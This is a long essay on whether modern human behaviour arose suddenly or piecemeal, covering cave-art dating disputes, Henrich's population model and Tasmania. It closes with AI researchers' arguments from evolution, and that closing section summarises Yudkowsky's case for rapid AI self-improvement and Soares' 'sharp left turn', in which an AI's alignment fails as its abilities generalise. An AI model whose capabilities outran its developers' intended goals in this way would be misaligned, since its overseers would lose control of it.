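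Engraved patterns are harder to explain by practical needs. In South Africa, people scratched designs into pieces of ochre at Blombos and engraved ostrich eggshells at Diepkloof. *Presumed Symbolic Use of Diurnal Raptors by Neanderthals* dates these finds to between 77,000 and 60,000 years ago. They have been among the best evidence for early symbolism in Africa, particularly the eggshells, because people repeated a limited set of designs on many pieces of shell.

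The oldest known engraving complicates the use of engraved patterns as a marker of modern behaviour. In 2015 Josephine Joordens and colleagues described a zigzag on a freshwater mussel shell that Eugène Dubois had collected at Trinil in Java in the 1890s. They dated sediment from inside the Trinil shells by luminescence and by the decay of potassium to argon, which put the shells between about 430,000 and 540,000 years old. They attributed the zigzag to *Homo erectus*, a much earlier human species whose fossils Dubois had found at the same site.

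The zigzag on the Trinil shell seems deliberate, but it is a single find from an old excavation, and no other engraving of similar age supports it. It could be a symbol, or an idle scratch by someone opening shellfish. Archaeologists who dismiss it as a doodle must then decide how many lines, on how many objects, would count as symbols. Requiring a repeated design is reasonable, and it favours Diepkloof, where designs recur, over Trinil. But any test that requires many examples counts against small groups.

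Neanderthals engraved too. At La Roche-Cotard in the Loire Valley, someone drew their fingers across the soft cave wall and left organised sets of lines. Luminescence dates indicate that sediment had sealed the cave by about 57,000 years ago, and the only stone tools inside belong to a Neanderthal tradition. Much earlier, about 170,000 years ago, Neanderthals broke off stalagmites more than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in France and arranged them in a large oval. No one has found a convincing practical purpose for the oval, and whether it had a symbolic one is also unknown.

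### Painted caves in Spain

Cave painting looked like a secure marker of *Homo sapiens* until 2018. Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues (2018), in *U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin of Iberian cave art*, then reported minimum ages for art in three Spanish caves:

| Cave | Art | Measured age of the crust on top | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Pasiega | Red ladder-shaped sign | 79,700 ± 14,900 years | 64,800 years |
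| Maltravieso | Red hand stencil | 70,100 (+3,800 or −3,400) years | 66,700 years |
| Ardales | Red paint on a mineral curtain | 68,100 (+3,000 or −2,600) years | 65,500 years |

Modern humans reached Europe between about 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, and only Neanderthals are known from Spain before then. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore concluded that Neanderthals were the artists.

The method depends on the thin mineral crusts that dripping water leaves on cave walls. The water carries dissolved uranium but hardly any thorium, so a new layer of crust starts with uranium alone. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, and the proportion of thorium shows how long the layer has been there. In the simplest case,

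R = 1 − e^(−λt),

where R is the radioactivity of thorium-230 divided by that of the uranium, t is the age in years, and λ is about 0.00000917 per year. A crust on top of a painting must be younger than the painting, so its age is a minimum for the art.

This works only if nothing has entered or left the crust since it formed. Uranium dissolves easily, and water can wash some of it out while leaving the thorium behind. R then rises and the layer looks too old. By the formula above, a 40,000-year-old layer would appear to be 65,000 years old if it had recently lost a little under a third of its uranium. A 20,000-year-old layer would have to lose nearly two-thirds. The real calculation is more complicated, but these figures give an idea of how large an error the critics' argument requires.

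White, Bosinski and colleagues (2020), in *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art*, argue that such errors are likely. At Nerja, another Spanish cave, uranium-thorium dating gave one crust an age of 56,000 to 60,000 years, while radiocarbon gave it no more than about 34,000. On a second crust, the two methods agreed. So uranium loss can produce false Neanderthal dates, but it does not always happen, and a researcher who uses only one method may not be able to tell whether it has.

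Hoffmann and colleagues had tried to check for uranium loss by dating several layers of each crust. The layers were older towards the paint, as expected, and the team thought it highly unlikely that leaching would affect every layer while preserving their order. White and colleagues reply that if a crust loses uranium steadily, the outer layers have had less time to lose it, so the order can survive even though all the ages are wrong. The objection is fair, but it does not show that any of the three crusts lost uranium.

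White and colleagues are more specific about La Pasiega, where only one of nearly 30 dated crusts is old enough to point to Neanderthals. A crust over the right side of the same sign is only about 3,000 years old, and most of the crusts nearby began growing after 12,000 years ago. These young dates do not contradict the old one, because each is a minimum age and a new crust can form over an old painting at any time. But White and colleagues ask why one crust started so much earlier than its neighbours and stopped growing about 50,000 years ago, and they think someone should study the history of the wall before accepting the date. The 64,800-year figure is also the bottom of a very wide range. The middle layer of the same crust gives a more precise minimum of about 53,000 years. If no uranium has escaped, the sign would still be too old for modern humans in Spain to have made.

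White and colleagues also doubt that all the red marks at Ardales are paintings, since some could be natural stains or accidental smears. The hand at Maltravieso is clearly a stencil, but five crust samples taken within five centimetres of it gave minimum ages from 14,700 to 66,700 years. Some other hands in that cave have shortened fingers, a feature otherwise known only from caves of the Gravettian, a much later tradition of *Homo sapiens*.

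White and colleagues point to over 130 direct radiocarbon dates for paintings in decorated caves and shelters, none older than 38,000 years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because radiocarbon dating needs carbon. Red ochre lacks the carbon found in black charcoal drawings, and all the early art that Hoffmann and colleagues discuss is red. If the oldest painters used only ochre, radiocarbon dating could not have dated their work.

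White and colleagues took no position on whether Neanderthals were capable of art. They argued that dates of 65,000 to 70,000 years for cave art should never be accepted on uranium-thorium alone, because they conflict with so much other evidence. More surprising claims reasonably require better evidence, but researchers who check only the dates that surprise them may miss similar errors in the dates they expected. Using a second dating method would guard against this better than interpreting the first more strictly. A surprising score on an AI test is likewise better checked with a different test, since running the same one again may just repeat its flaw.

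### The oldest art in Sulawesi

Cave art on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi now has a greater minimum age than Spain's. In 2024, *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* described a painted scene at Leang Karampuang in which human-like figures interact with a pig. The researchers dated it to at least 51,200 years ago by using a laser to sample the crust in finer detail than before. The same technique raised the minimum age of a hunting scene at another cave by about 4,000 years. Both scenes remain important because they show recognisable figures, while the early Spanish art consists of signs, colour and a hand.

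In January 2026 Griffith University announced a still older work, a faint hand stencil in the cave of Liang Metanduno on Muna, a small island off Sulawesi. Someone had later narrowed the fingers so that the hand looked like a claw. Ynetnews' *World's oldest cave art found in Indonesia, dating back nearly 68,000 years* gives a uranium-series age of 71,600 years, plus or minus 3,800, for the crust above the stencil. The stencil is therefore at least 67,800 years old, about 1,000 years more than the minimum age for Maltravieso. In October, AsiaOne's *The world's oldest cave paintings in Indonesia under threat of wildfires* (2026), a report on heat and smoke that could speed up the art's decay, still gave Sulawesi the record.

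Griffith University attributes the stencil to *Homo sapiens*, probably people closely related to the ancestors of Indigenous Australians. John Hawks, a member of the *Homo naledi* team, disagrees. He writes in *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi* that the stone tools at one well-studied site on the island hardly changed from before 130,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, and so give no sign of newcomers when the stencil was made. Hawks thinks the makers could have been earlier inhabitants, possibly Denisovans, a group related to Neanderthals and known mostly from DNA.

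According to Hawks, the discoverers infer partly from the art itself that modern humans were present. Anyone who then used the stencil as evidence that only modern humans made art would repeat the circular reasoning that Meneganzin and Currie criticised. The Spanish team instead inferred the artist's species from the date and the known inhabitants. On Sulawesi, researchers using that approach would have to leave the species open until they found human bones of the right age. Tools might help, but two species can make similar tools, so an unchanged toolmaking tradition does not exclude modern humans.

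The dating is also disputed. In March 2026 Georges Sauvet, one of White's co-authors, extended the earlier criticism to Sulawesi. Live Science's *Scientists claimed the world's oldest rock art is 67,800 years old* (2026) reports that Sauvet considers uranium-thorium dates unacceptable unless another method confirms them. Hawks finds the Sulawesi team's answer more persuasive. Water seeping in from outside should remove more uranium from the outer layers than from the inner ones, making the outer layers look older. The team found no such reversal. That counts against leaching from the surface, but it does not rule out the slow, steady loss that White and colleagues described in Spain.

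In 2020 White and colleagues accepted Indonesian dates of about 40,000 years because the samples came from very thin layers in the right order. The later Indonesian work also uses fine sampling, so by their standard its dates are more trustworthy than the Spanish ones. But it would still fail their rule that ages of 65,000 years or more need support from another method. Anyone who accepts the Muna stencil on uranium dates alone therefore needs a technical reason, not one based on the supposed artist's species, to reject the Spanish dates. The finer Indonesian sampling may be such a reason.

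The table separates the different ways the markers have changed. "Disputed" means specialists still disagree about the find or its date.

| Marker | Moved earlier? | Spread to other species? | Lost its agreed meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Only if the *Homo naledi* claim holds: at least 241,000 years (disputed) | Neanderthals, widely accepted; *Homo naledi*, disputed | Largely: people can place a body deliberately without symbolism |
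| Shell beads | Yes: from about 75,000 to at least 142,000 years | Neanderthals, at about 115,000 years (use as ornaments disputed) | Partly: the oldest have natural holes |
| Ochre | Yes: at least 200,000 years | Neanderthals or their ancestors | Largely: it also has practical uses |
| Engraved patterns | At least 430,000 years if the Trinil zigzag counts | Neanderthals, with good evidence; *Homo erectus*, from one object | Partly: repeated designs still carry weight, single marks much less |
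| Cave painting | From about 40,000 to at least 67,800 years (dating disputed) | Neanderthals in Spain and perhaps Denisovans in Sulawesi, both disputed | Less than the others: the main disputes concern age and maker |

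## Did modern behaviour arrive at once or piece by piece?

Archaeologists can learn from the oldest bead or engraving that somebody could make one by a certain date, but they learn much less about how many people did so, how long the practice lasted or why it began. People who accept the same dates can therefore still disagree about whether modern behaviour arrived in one step and what caused it.

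### The rival explanations

The archaeologist Richard Klein argues that a genetic change affecting the brain made modern behaviour possible about 50,000 years ago. In 2006 Mellars proposed an earlier burst in southern Africa, between about 80,000 and 60,000 years ago. He thought adaptation to a changing environment might explain it but did not rule out a change in the brain. McBrearty and Brooks expected innovations to build up gradually from the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

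Francesco d'Errico favours a "cultural model" that includes more than one human species. Neanderthals and modern humans may have inherited most of the necessary abilities from a common ancestor. Whether a group made beads, and whether its descendants kept making them, would then have depended on population, environment and how well people learned from one another.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What archaeologists should find | Main difficulty |
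|---|---|---|---|
| Klein: late genetic change | A change in the brain about 50,000 years ago | Few modern traits before that date and a lasting package after it | Earlier African finds, and no matching genetic change |
| Mellars: earlier African burst | Environmental change, perhaps with a change in the brain | A cluster of innovations in southern Africa, followed by expansion | Many of the innovations disappeared again |
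| McBrearty and Brooks: gradual build-up | Abilities that came with the species | Innovations accumulating across Africa | Different regions gained and lost traits at different times |
| d'Errico: cultural model | Social and environmental conditions acting on shared abilities | Traits that come and go in several species | So many causes are available that almost any record could fit |

Southern Africa is a good place to compare these predictions, because people there lost practices as well as inventing them. Sterelny and Hiscock date the Still Bay tradition to about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. People in this tradition used red pigment, wore shell beads and carved bone. They heated stone before working it and finished their spearheads by pressing off small flakes. In the somewhat later Howiesons Poort tradition, people made beads from ostrich eggshell instead of seashells, and tipped their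 weapons with small, standardised arrowheads. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) report in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* that such practices disappeared from the African record between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago. They became stable and widespread only from about 40,000 years ago.

A change in the brain alone cannot explain this pattern. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) considers a cognitive upgrade about 100,000 years ago. This could explain the scattered markers of 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not their disappearance and later return. Christopher Henshilwood and Benoît Dubreuil suggested in 2011 that evolution had reorganised the brain regions people use to work out what others are thinking. Even if they were right, something else must have determined when people used the new ability.

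The losses are also evidence against a steady build-up. Scerri and Will tested and rejected three popular scenarios, which were that modern behaviour arrived as a package, that it emerged gradually across Africa, and that it was directly linked to changes in the brain. The pattern is a mosaic in which traits appeared, combined and vanished at different times in different regions. Some lasted longer than others, and there were long stretches with little change.

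"Piece by piece" describes the arrival of modern behaviour better than "at once", as long as it does not suggest that people kept every skill they acquired. There was still some overall direction. Sterelny and Hiscock describe a basic set of Middle Stone Age skills that spread early and widely: striking flakes from prepared cores, fixing stone to handles and fetching stone from a distance. Many regional innovations followed between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, and after that the pace of innovation increased again.

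### The strongest case for a late change

Klein can accept a few early beads without giving up his explanation, because he can still point to the much denser and more lasting record after about 50,000 years ago. The Later Stone Age in Africa and the Upper Palaeolithic in Eurasia began at nearly the same time, and in Europe and western Asia most of the new features appeared together and fairly quickly. Powell and colleagues favour a different cause, but they too describe this period as the first with a consistent presence of symbolic behaviour. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall similarly thinks that Neanderthals expressed symbolic intelligence less systematically than modern humans did.

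Klein also argued that the new behaviours formed a package that made people much better at surviving and reproducing. Stone Pages quotes his conclusion that they signal "true evolutionary change as opposed to mere historical change". Such an advantage would help explain why the package lasted when earlier innovations had not. But useful practices can also spread by copying, as farming later did.

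A late genetic change should be visible in living people's DNA. When a very helpful gene variant spreads quickly, the DNA beside it spreads too, leaving a stretch of the genome with unusually little variation. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. In 2016 Swapan Mallick and colleagues compared genomes from many populations and found no species-wide sweep just before 50,000 years ago. Researchers had proposed one variant as the crucial change, but according to American Scientist it later turned up in Neanderthal DNA too.

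These results are strong evidence against a single powerful mutation, but weaker evidence against small changes in many genes, which would leave fainter traces. Klein has allowed for a new combination of genes as well as a lone mutation, but a combination is harder to test.

Geography poses another problem for a change just before the Upper Palaeolithic, similar to the one Renfrew saw with language. Powell and colleagues point out that the change would have had to spread around the world within the last 45,000 years, or else human groups today would differ in the relevant capacity. The date also looks too late if language was the crucial ability, because *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) places language at 135,000 years ago.

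The change was also much less abrupt outside Europe and western Asia. In southern Siberia and north-east Asia, people were making very small stone tools by some point between 43,000 and 27,000 years ago, but the fuller set of Upper Palaeolithic traits appeared only about 22,000 years ago. Ornaments and ochre became widespread in southern Asia about 30,000 years ago, and in Australia perhaps 10,000 years after that. Klein and Tattersall are right that something important changed in the later record, but the uneven timing suggests that local conditions caused much of the change, whatever had happened to people's brains.

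### A threshold without a change in minds

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed mathematically how one population could accumulate skill while another lost it, even though their members learned equally well. In his model, each person has a skill score, which might measure how straight an arrow they can make. All the learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the next person to copy. Skill can therefore rise even if the typical copy is worse than the original, provided enough people are trying.

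Henrich drew each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high scores. This gives

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N),

where Δz̄ is the change in average skill per generation and N is the number of people in the pool of learners. The most likely result of copying falls short of the best person's skill by α, and β measures how widely the results vary. The constant ε is about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm.

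The formula is what learners gain by copying the best person instead of an average one, minus what they lose on average in copying. The best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, so that is the gain. The average loss is α − βε, which is less than α because the long tail of lucky results pulls the average result above the most likely one.

The average stays the same when the gain equals the loss. This happens at the critical population,

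N* = exp(α/β − ε).

If α is seven times β, the critical population is about 616 learners. With β set at 1, a population of 1,000 gains about 0.49 points per generation and one of 400 loses about 0.43. Anyone who tested each person's learning ability separately would find no difference between the two populations, and an evaluator who tests AI agents one at a time could miss a similar effect.

The critical population depends strongly on how hard the skill is to copy. The table applies Henrich's formula to four hypothetical skills, again with β set to 1.

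| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,549 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, people would start getting worse at the skill of difficulty 8 but keep improving at the two easier ones. A growing population would pass the thresholds for easy skills before those for hard ones. In this model, modern behaviour would therefore arrive piece by piece, even though every skill has a sharp threshold.

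Change can be slow even after a population crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 616, a population of 630 would raise its average skill by only about 0.02 points per generation. A faster change requires a jump in the number of people who learn from one another. Two isolated groups of 400 would each lose the skill in the example above. If they began to learn from each other as a single pool of 800, both would start to improve, with no change in the total population or in anyone's brain.

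Population size has a steeper effect in other models. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), separate populations develop their own inventions, and migrants bring these together for people to combine. Small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits. Some combinations also let the population grow, which raises the number of traits it can be expected to hold.

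### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built his model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

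The archaeological evidence for loss is clearest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone ones by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 some 3,000 years later. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also became less common and then vanished at roughly the same time, although one researcher thinks they came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. People continued to make stone tools throughout and even improved them a little.

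Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave him about 1,000 people learning any particular craft. He argued that isolation had reduced the pool of learners enough for hard skills to decline but not enough to stop improvements in easier ones. He assumed that every human group has the same mental abilities and rejected an earlier description of Tasmanian history as a "slow strangulation of the mind".

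Some archaeologists had proposed that Tasmanians found certain tools unnecessary in a cold maritime climate. Henrich compared them with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate but used nets, sewn clothing and canoes with paddles. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with people further north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples' equipment for getting food, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest.

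A small population could also lose a practice by chance, for instance if the few people who knew it died young. But Henrich thought people would soon have reinvented something as useful as warm clothing. In his model, they can reinvent it many times and still lose it, because too few people learn from each inventor to make up for errors in copying.

The comparison with the mainland has a serious weakness, because Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, such as the boomerang, in which case they didn't forget how to make them. Henrich himself wrote that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" these tools. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing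 the end on a rough surface. Yet Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build waterproof shelters and perform elaborate songs and dances, all of which would have been harder to learn.

This is damaging because the model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first. Henrich could reply that people probably used some of the bone tools to make fitted clothing, so an easy tool may have disappeared along with a harder craft. That is plausible, but the evidence for the clothing is indirect. The two sides also describe the same boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along as they swam. Tasmania illustrates how a population could lose skills without becoming less intelligent, but the evidence does not firmly establish that this happened.

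### Can population explain the wider record?

Powell and colleagues extended Henrich's model to many connected groups. Their simulated learners first copied a parent and could then improve by learning from another adult, with skilled adults more likely to be chosen. Everyone started with a skill score of 10, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs, each lasting 100 generations.

In the simulation, adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference. Population density and how far people moved between groups mattered more. In one experiment, half of the simulated world had ten times the population density of the other half. Average skill stayed higher in the denser half, even though people could migrate between the two. Neighbouring peoples with identical abilities could therefore have left very different remains over a long period.

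Powell and colleagues then compared the model with real dates. They used an estimate from mitochondrial DNA that Europe had an "effective" population of 2,905 at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, 45,000 years ago. Effective population is a genetic measure that is usually much smaller than a headcount. They treated the resulting density, about one effective person per 3,000 square kilometres, as the level needed for modern behaviour, and worked out when other regions had reached it.

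| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | Archaeological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | Many markers from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not continuously |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | Roughly matches the first evidence there |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | From about 30,000 years ago |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | Full package from about 22,000 years ago |

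The African date is encouraging, but the two Asian dates are about 20,000 years too early. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated early Asian populations, or that groups in southern Asia had too little contact with one another. The European figure is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from about 280 to 15,900, so the critical density could be far from their estimate.

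Powell and colleagues' data also fail to explain the African losses. In their model, people lose skills when the population falls or breaks up, but the genetic estimates show no fall in Africa between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago. They reply that the method could miss short crashes. The climate was worsening from about 75,000 years ago, and people may have largely abandoned the Howiesons Poort sites by 60,000 years ago. A crash is therefore possible, but the data they used for the other dates show no sign of one.

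They argued that population could account for the pattern even if all modern humans had the necessary capacities from the start, but they did not claim to have ruled out a biological change. Mark Thomas, one of the three, said the explanation needed no "magic spark", according to Stone Pages.

### The argument over population size

Vaesen and colleagues criticised both models in 2016 for their assumptions about how people learn. If children learn only from their parents, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour, larger populations do not become more skilled. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents are often the main teachers. Vaesen and colleagues also objected to defining a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, since other researchers measure complexity by counting a tool's parts or looking at how those parts depend on one another.

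They doubt that people would respond to a loss of skill by adopting simpler tools. Suppose disease kills some members of a fishing community, and the survivors' nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100. The survivors might carry on as before because there are fewer people to feed. They could also practise more, trade more or eat something else.

Newer evidence on timing also counts against Powell and colleagues' explanation. Vaesen and colleagues cite recent genetic estimates, based on more parts of the genome, in which African populations were shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, just as modern traits were appearing, and Europe's population was at a historic low when the Upper Palaeolithic began. Klein and his team also looked for signs that larger populations explained the changes in South Africa, and found none. These findings weaken a rival to Klein's explanation, but they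 don't identify the genetic change it requires.

Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Six found no effect of population size. Four of those six found that only environmental risk, roughly the chance of running short of food, mattered.

In their reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defended the assumption that people learn from the most skilled. Children and adults do this in experiments, and the field studies that Vaesen and colleagues had cited mostly show people learning from their parents first and from more successful people later. Henrich's original paper had also allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

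Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)].

If p is one-fifth, skill changes one-fifth as fast, but the critical population stays the same. The link with population disappears only if p is zero, so this part of the reply seems persuasive.

Henrich and colleagues also argue that the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, but the studies counted members of particular groups, many of which had extensive contact with their neighbours. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the positive results, which could also reflect a poor measure of contact. It also makes the theory hard to test on the distant past, because nobody can count who learned from whom 70,000 years ago.

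Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups became more skilled at new tasks. These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not that it was strong enough to shape the archaeological record over thousands of years, when climate and food supply were also changing.

The type of society may matter too. Both positive studies in the review by Vaesen and colleagues dealt with food producers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard was also one of the critics in 2016, so at least one critic had published evidence for the other side. Vaesen and colleagues point out that large societies often have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who improve through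 practice, so a large pool of learners may not be the reason for their better tools.

The evidence for population size is weaker among hunter-gatherers, who more closely resemble the people of the Middle Stone Age. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) describes several surveys in which environmental risk predicted the complexity of hunter-gatherer toolkits better than population density did. It also notes that alternating warm and cold periods would have made food supplies in Africa less reliable. Population size probably mattered in some places, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause everywhere.

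### How ways of life came loose from individual ability

Sterelny and Hiscock treat population as only one part of the explanation. They argue that people's tools are a reasonable guide to individual ability only when culture is not cumulative. When it is, a person can use a bow that no individual could have invented from scratch, and archaeologists who find the bow learn as much about the society as about its maker's brain.

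Sterelny and Hiscock think that several developments reinforced one another as culture accumulated. The most important change in population was that groups became better connected, since more people crowded into closed groups might only have competed more. In most known forager societies, people move between camps and sometimes gather in larger numbers, and a typical person sees hundreds of others making tools over a lifetime. Kinship terms, gifts, shared rituals and common languages help keep these networks open. People had to develop those customs too, so the networks and the culture must have grown together.

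Changes in social networks could also explain the patchy record of beads and pigments. Small, isolated groups have little use for badges of identity because everyone already knows everyone else. Badges become useful when people regularly meet others they know only slightly. Sterelny and Hiscock add that a child could learn what a painted shield meant by noticing who carried it, which would not take an especially sophisticated mind. On this account, beads might disappear when a network broke up and return when people rebuilt it.

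Childhood was also important. Among recent foragers, children from about four to twelve spend most of the day in mixed-age groups with little supervision. They learn by watching, practising and playing with small versions of adult tools. When adults teach explicitly, they mainly teach social rules, specialised knowledge and the hardest skills. This works well only if adults find enough food to support years of learning and predators mostly stay away from the camp. This kind of childhood therefore depended on skills that earlier generations had built up.

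Technology made more technology possible. People who have glue for one tool can try it on another, and those who can make cord can go on to make nets, snares, boats and bows. Anyone who sees a knife with a handle also learns that such a thing can be made. But some improvements take a lot of effort at first. A weak, inaccurate bow is worse than a good spear, so hunters need time and spare food to develop a bow worth using. A hungry group might never manage it, even if its members were very clever.

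The time and effort new tools require could also explain why some techniques appeared early without catching on. Before the Middle Stone Age, people occasionally struck flakes from prepared cores and fixed stone points to handles. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that these tasks may have been near the limit of what earlier humans could do, but they also suggest that new techniques are easily lost. A new technique is slow and difficult, so few people practise it, children have little chance to learn it, and a few unlucky deaths can end it.

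Human brains do much of their growing after birth, which gives culture more chance to shape how people think, as literacy does. Sterelny and Hiscock suggest that people became better at combining information from different sources, partly through biological evolution and partly through culture. They see no sharp line between minds that could accumulate culture and those that could not.

They estimate that *Homo sapiens* groups were living much like recent foragers by some point between roughly 60,000 and 15,000 years ago. Large collective projects, such as big fish traps and long barriers for driving game, may have come later, since all the evidence for them so far dates from after the last Ice Age. So even the final stage of becoming "modern" was spread over a long period.

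Sterelny and Hiscock have a plausible mechanism for both accumulation and loss, which Klein's explanation lacks. But even if social and environmental causes could explain the record on their own, they may not have been responsible for it. Also, much of the evidence about childhood and social networks comes from recent foragers.

Neanderthals provide one test of the social explanation. If Sterelny and Hiscock are right, Neanderthals should show a weaker version of the African pattern, because their groups seem to have been smaller and less connected, and their children often went short of food. The evidence so far is suggestive but thin. It would count against the social explanation, and make a difference in innate ability more likely, if we found good evidence that Neanderthals had large, open networks and plenty of food but still failed to accumulate new techniques.

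## What have AI researchers inferred from human evolution?

Some AI researchers have argued from human evolution that AI will suddenly become much more capable, and others have replied that evolution is little or no evidence for this. Both sides usually compare humans with chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours several million years ago. Archaeologists who argue about behavioural modernity mostly compare groups of humans from the last 300,000 years. A new find, such as a bead, can therefore undermine a theory about the Upper Palaeolithic without affecting an argument based on chimpanzees.

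### Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether a self-improving AI could keep going or would soon run out of easy improvements.

1. Natural selection greatly improved the intelligence of our ancestors without needing ever more time or enormously larger brains.
2. Natural selection is slow and blind, whereas engineers can plan ahead.
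3. An AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next one. Humans have never been able to do this with their own brains.
4. So once an AI is good enough to start this process, its ability should rise very quickly.

Human evolution is evidence mainly for the claim that natural selection made steady progress. By Yudkowsky's dates, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative with an ape-sized brain, and *Homo sapiens* appeared about 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Our brains are also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. They use around a fifth of the body's energy, and Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, they would have shrunk as they became more efficient.

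Selection for intelligence may have become more intense, so the later step may have taken less time but more selection. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it doesn't make steeply diminishing returns plausible. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations, or some 200,000 years. Yudkowsky argues that if improvements to the brain had come to offer such small advantages, there would have been little further evolution to observe.

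None of this requires a late revolution in human behaviour. The weak point is how Yudkowsky judges the size of the mental gains. Besides brain size, he relies on throat shapes, tools and campfires, which he thinks show steady or slightly accelerating progress. But once culture accumulates, better tools are poor evidence of better brains, as Sterelny and Hiscock argue. Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain size is also a problematic measure, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

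He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us. *Homo sapiens* had close rivals for most of its history, including Neanderthals, who used pigments and buried some of their dead. These rivals don't quite fit his argument, because they inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us. But we are alone now partly because they died out, so our isolation is weaker evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain than it first appears.

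### Could culture have been a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky himself raises the more serious difficulty that part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must come from accumulated knowledge, because humans are far more numerous and much better at communicating. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species gets the benefit of crossing it only once.

A culture's technology can depend on a great deal of knowledge. *The cultural evolution of technology* describes how the Central Inuit kept snow houses at about 10°C with carved soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, and hunted seals with harpoons made of several parts. Written instructions for all their technology would fill hundreds of pages. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for why humans have such complex cultures. In one, described by Stout and Hecht (2017), the main reason is that individuals evolved greater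 intelligence. Crediting more of the gap to culture leaves less to credit to individual brains.

Yudkowsky replies that individual intelligence is needed too, since chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly to one another. He also suggests humans may be only just over the threshold. AIs could copy themselves and pass on complete skills, which no human teacher can do. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot.

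The archaeological record gives some support to the idea that culture deserves much of the credit, because the largest changes in how people lived came long after brains reached their present size. It gives less support to the idea that humans crossed a threshold only once. People in southern Africa accumulated practices and then lost them, so if there was a threshold, a population could fall back below it.

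### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, uses the comparison more directly. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in areas far from anything in their training. He expects their alignment, meaning their developers' success in giving them the intended goals, to fail at the same moment. Natural selection, he argues, has given us the only real example of general intelligence developing. When *Homo sapiens* appeared, graphs of what animals could do, such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, bent sharply, so he expects a similar bend when an AI becomes general enough.

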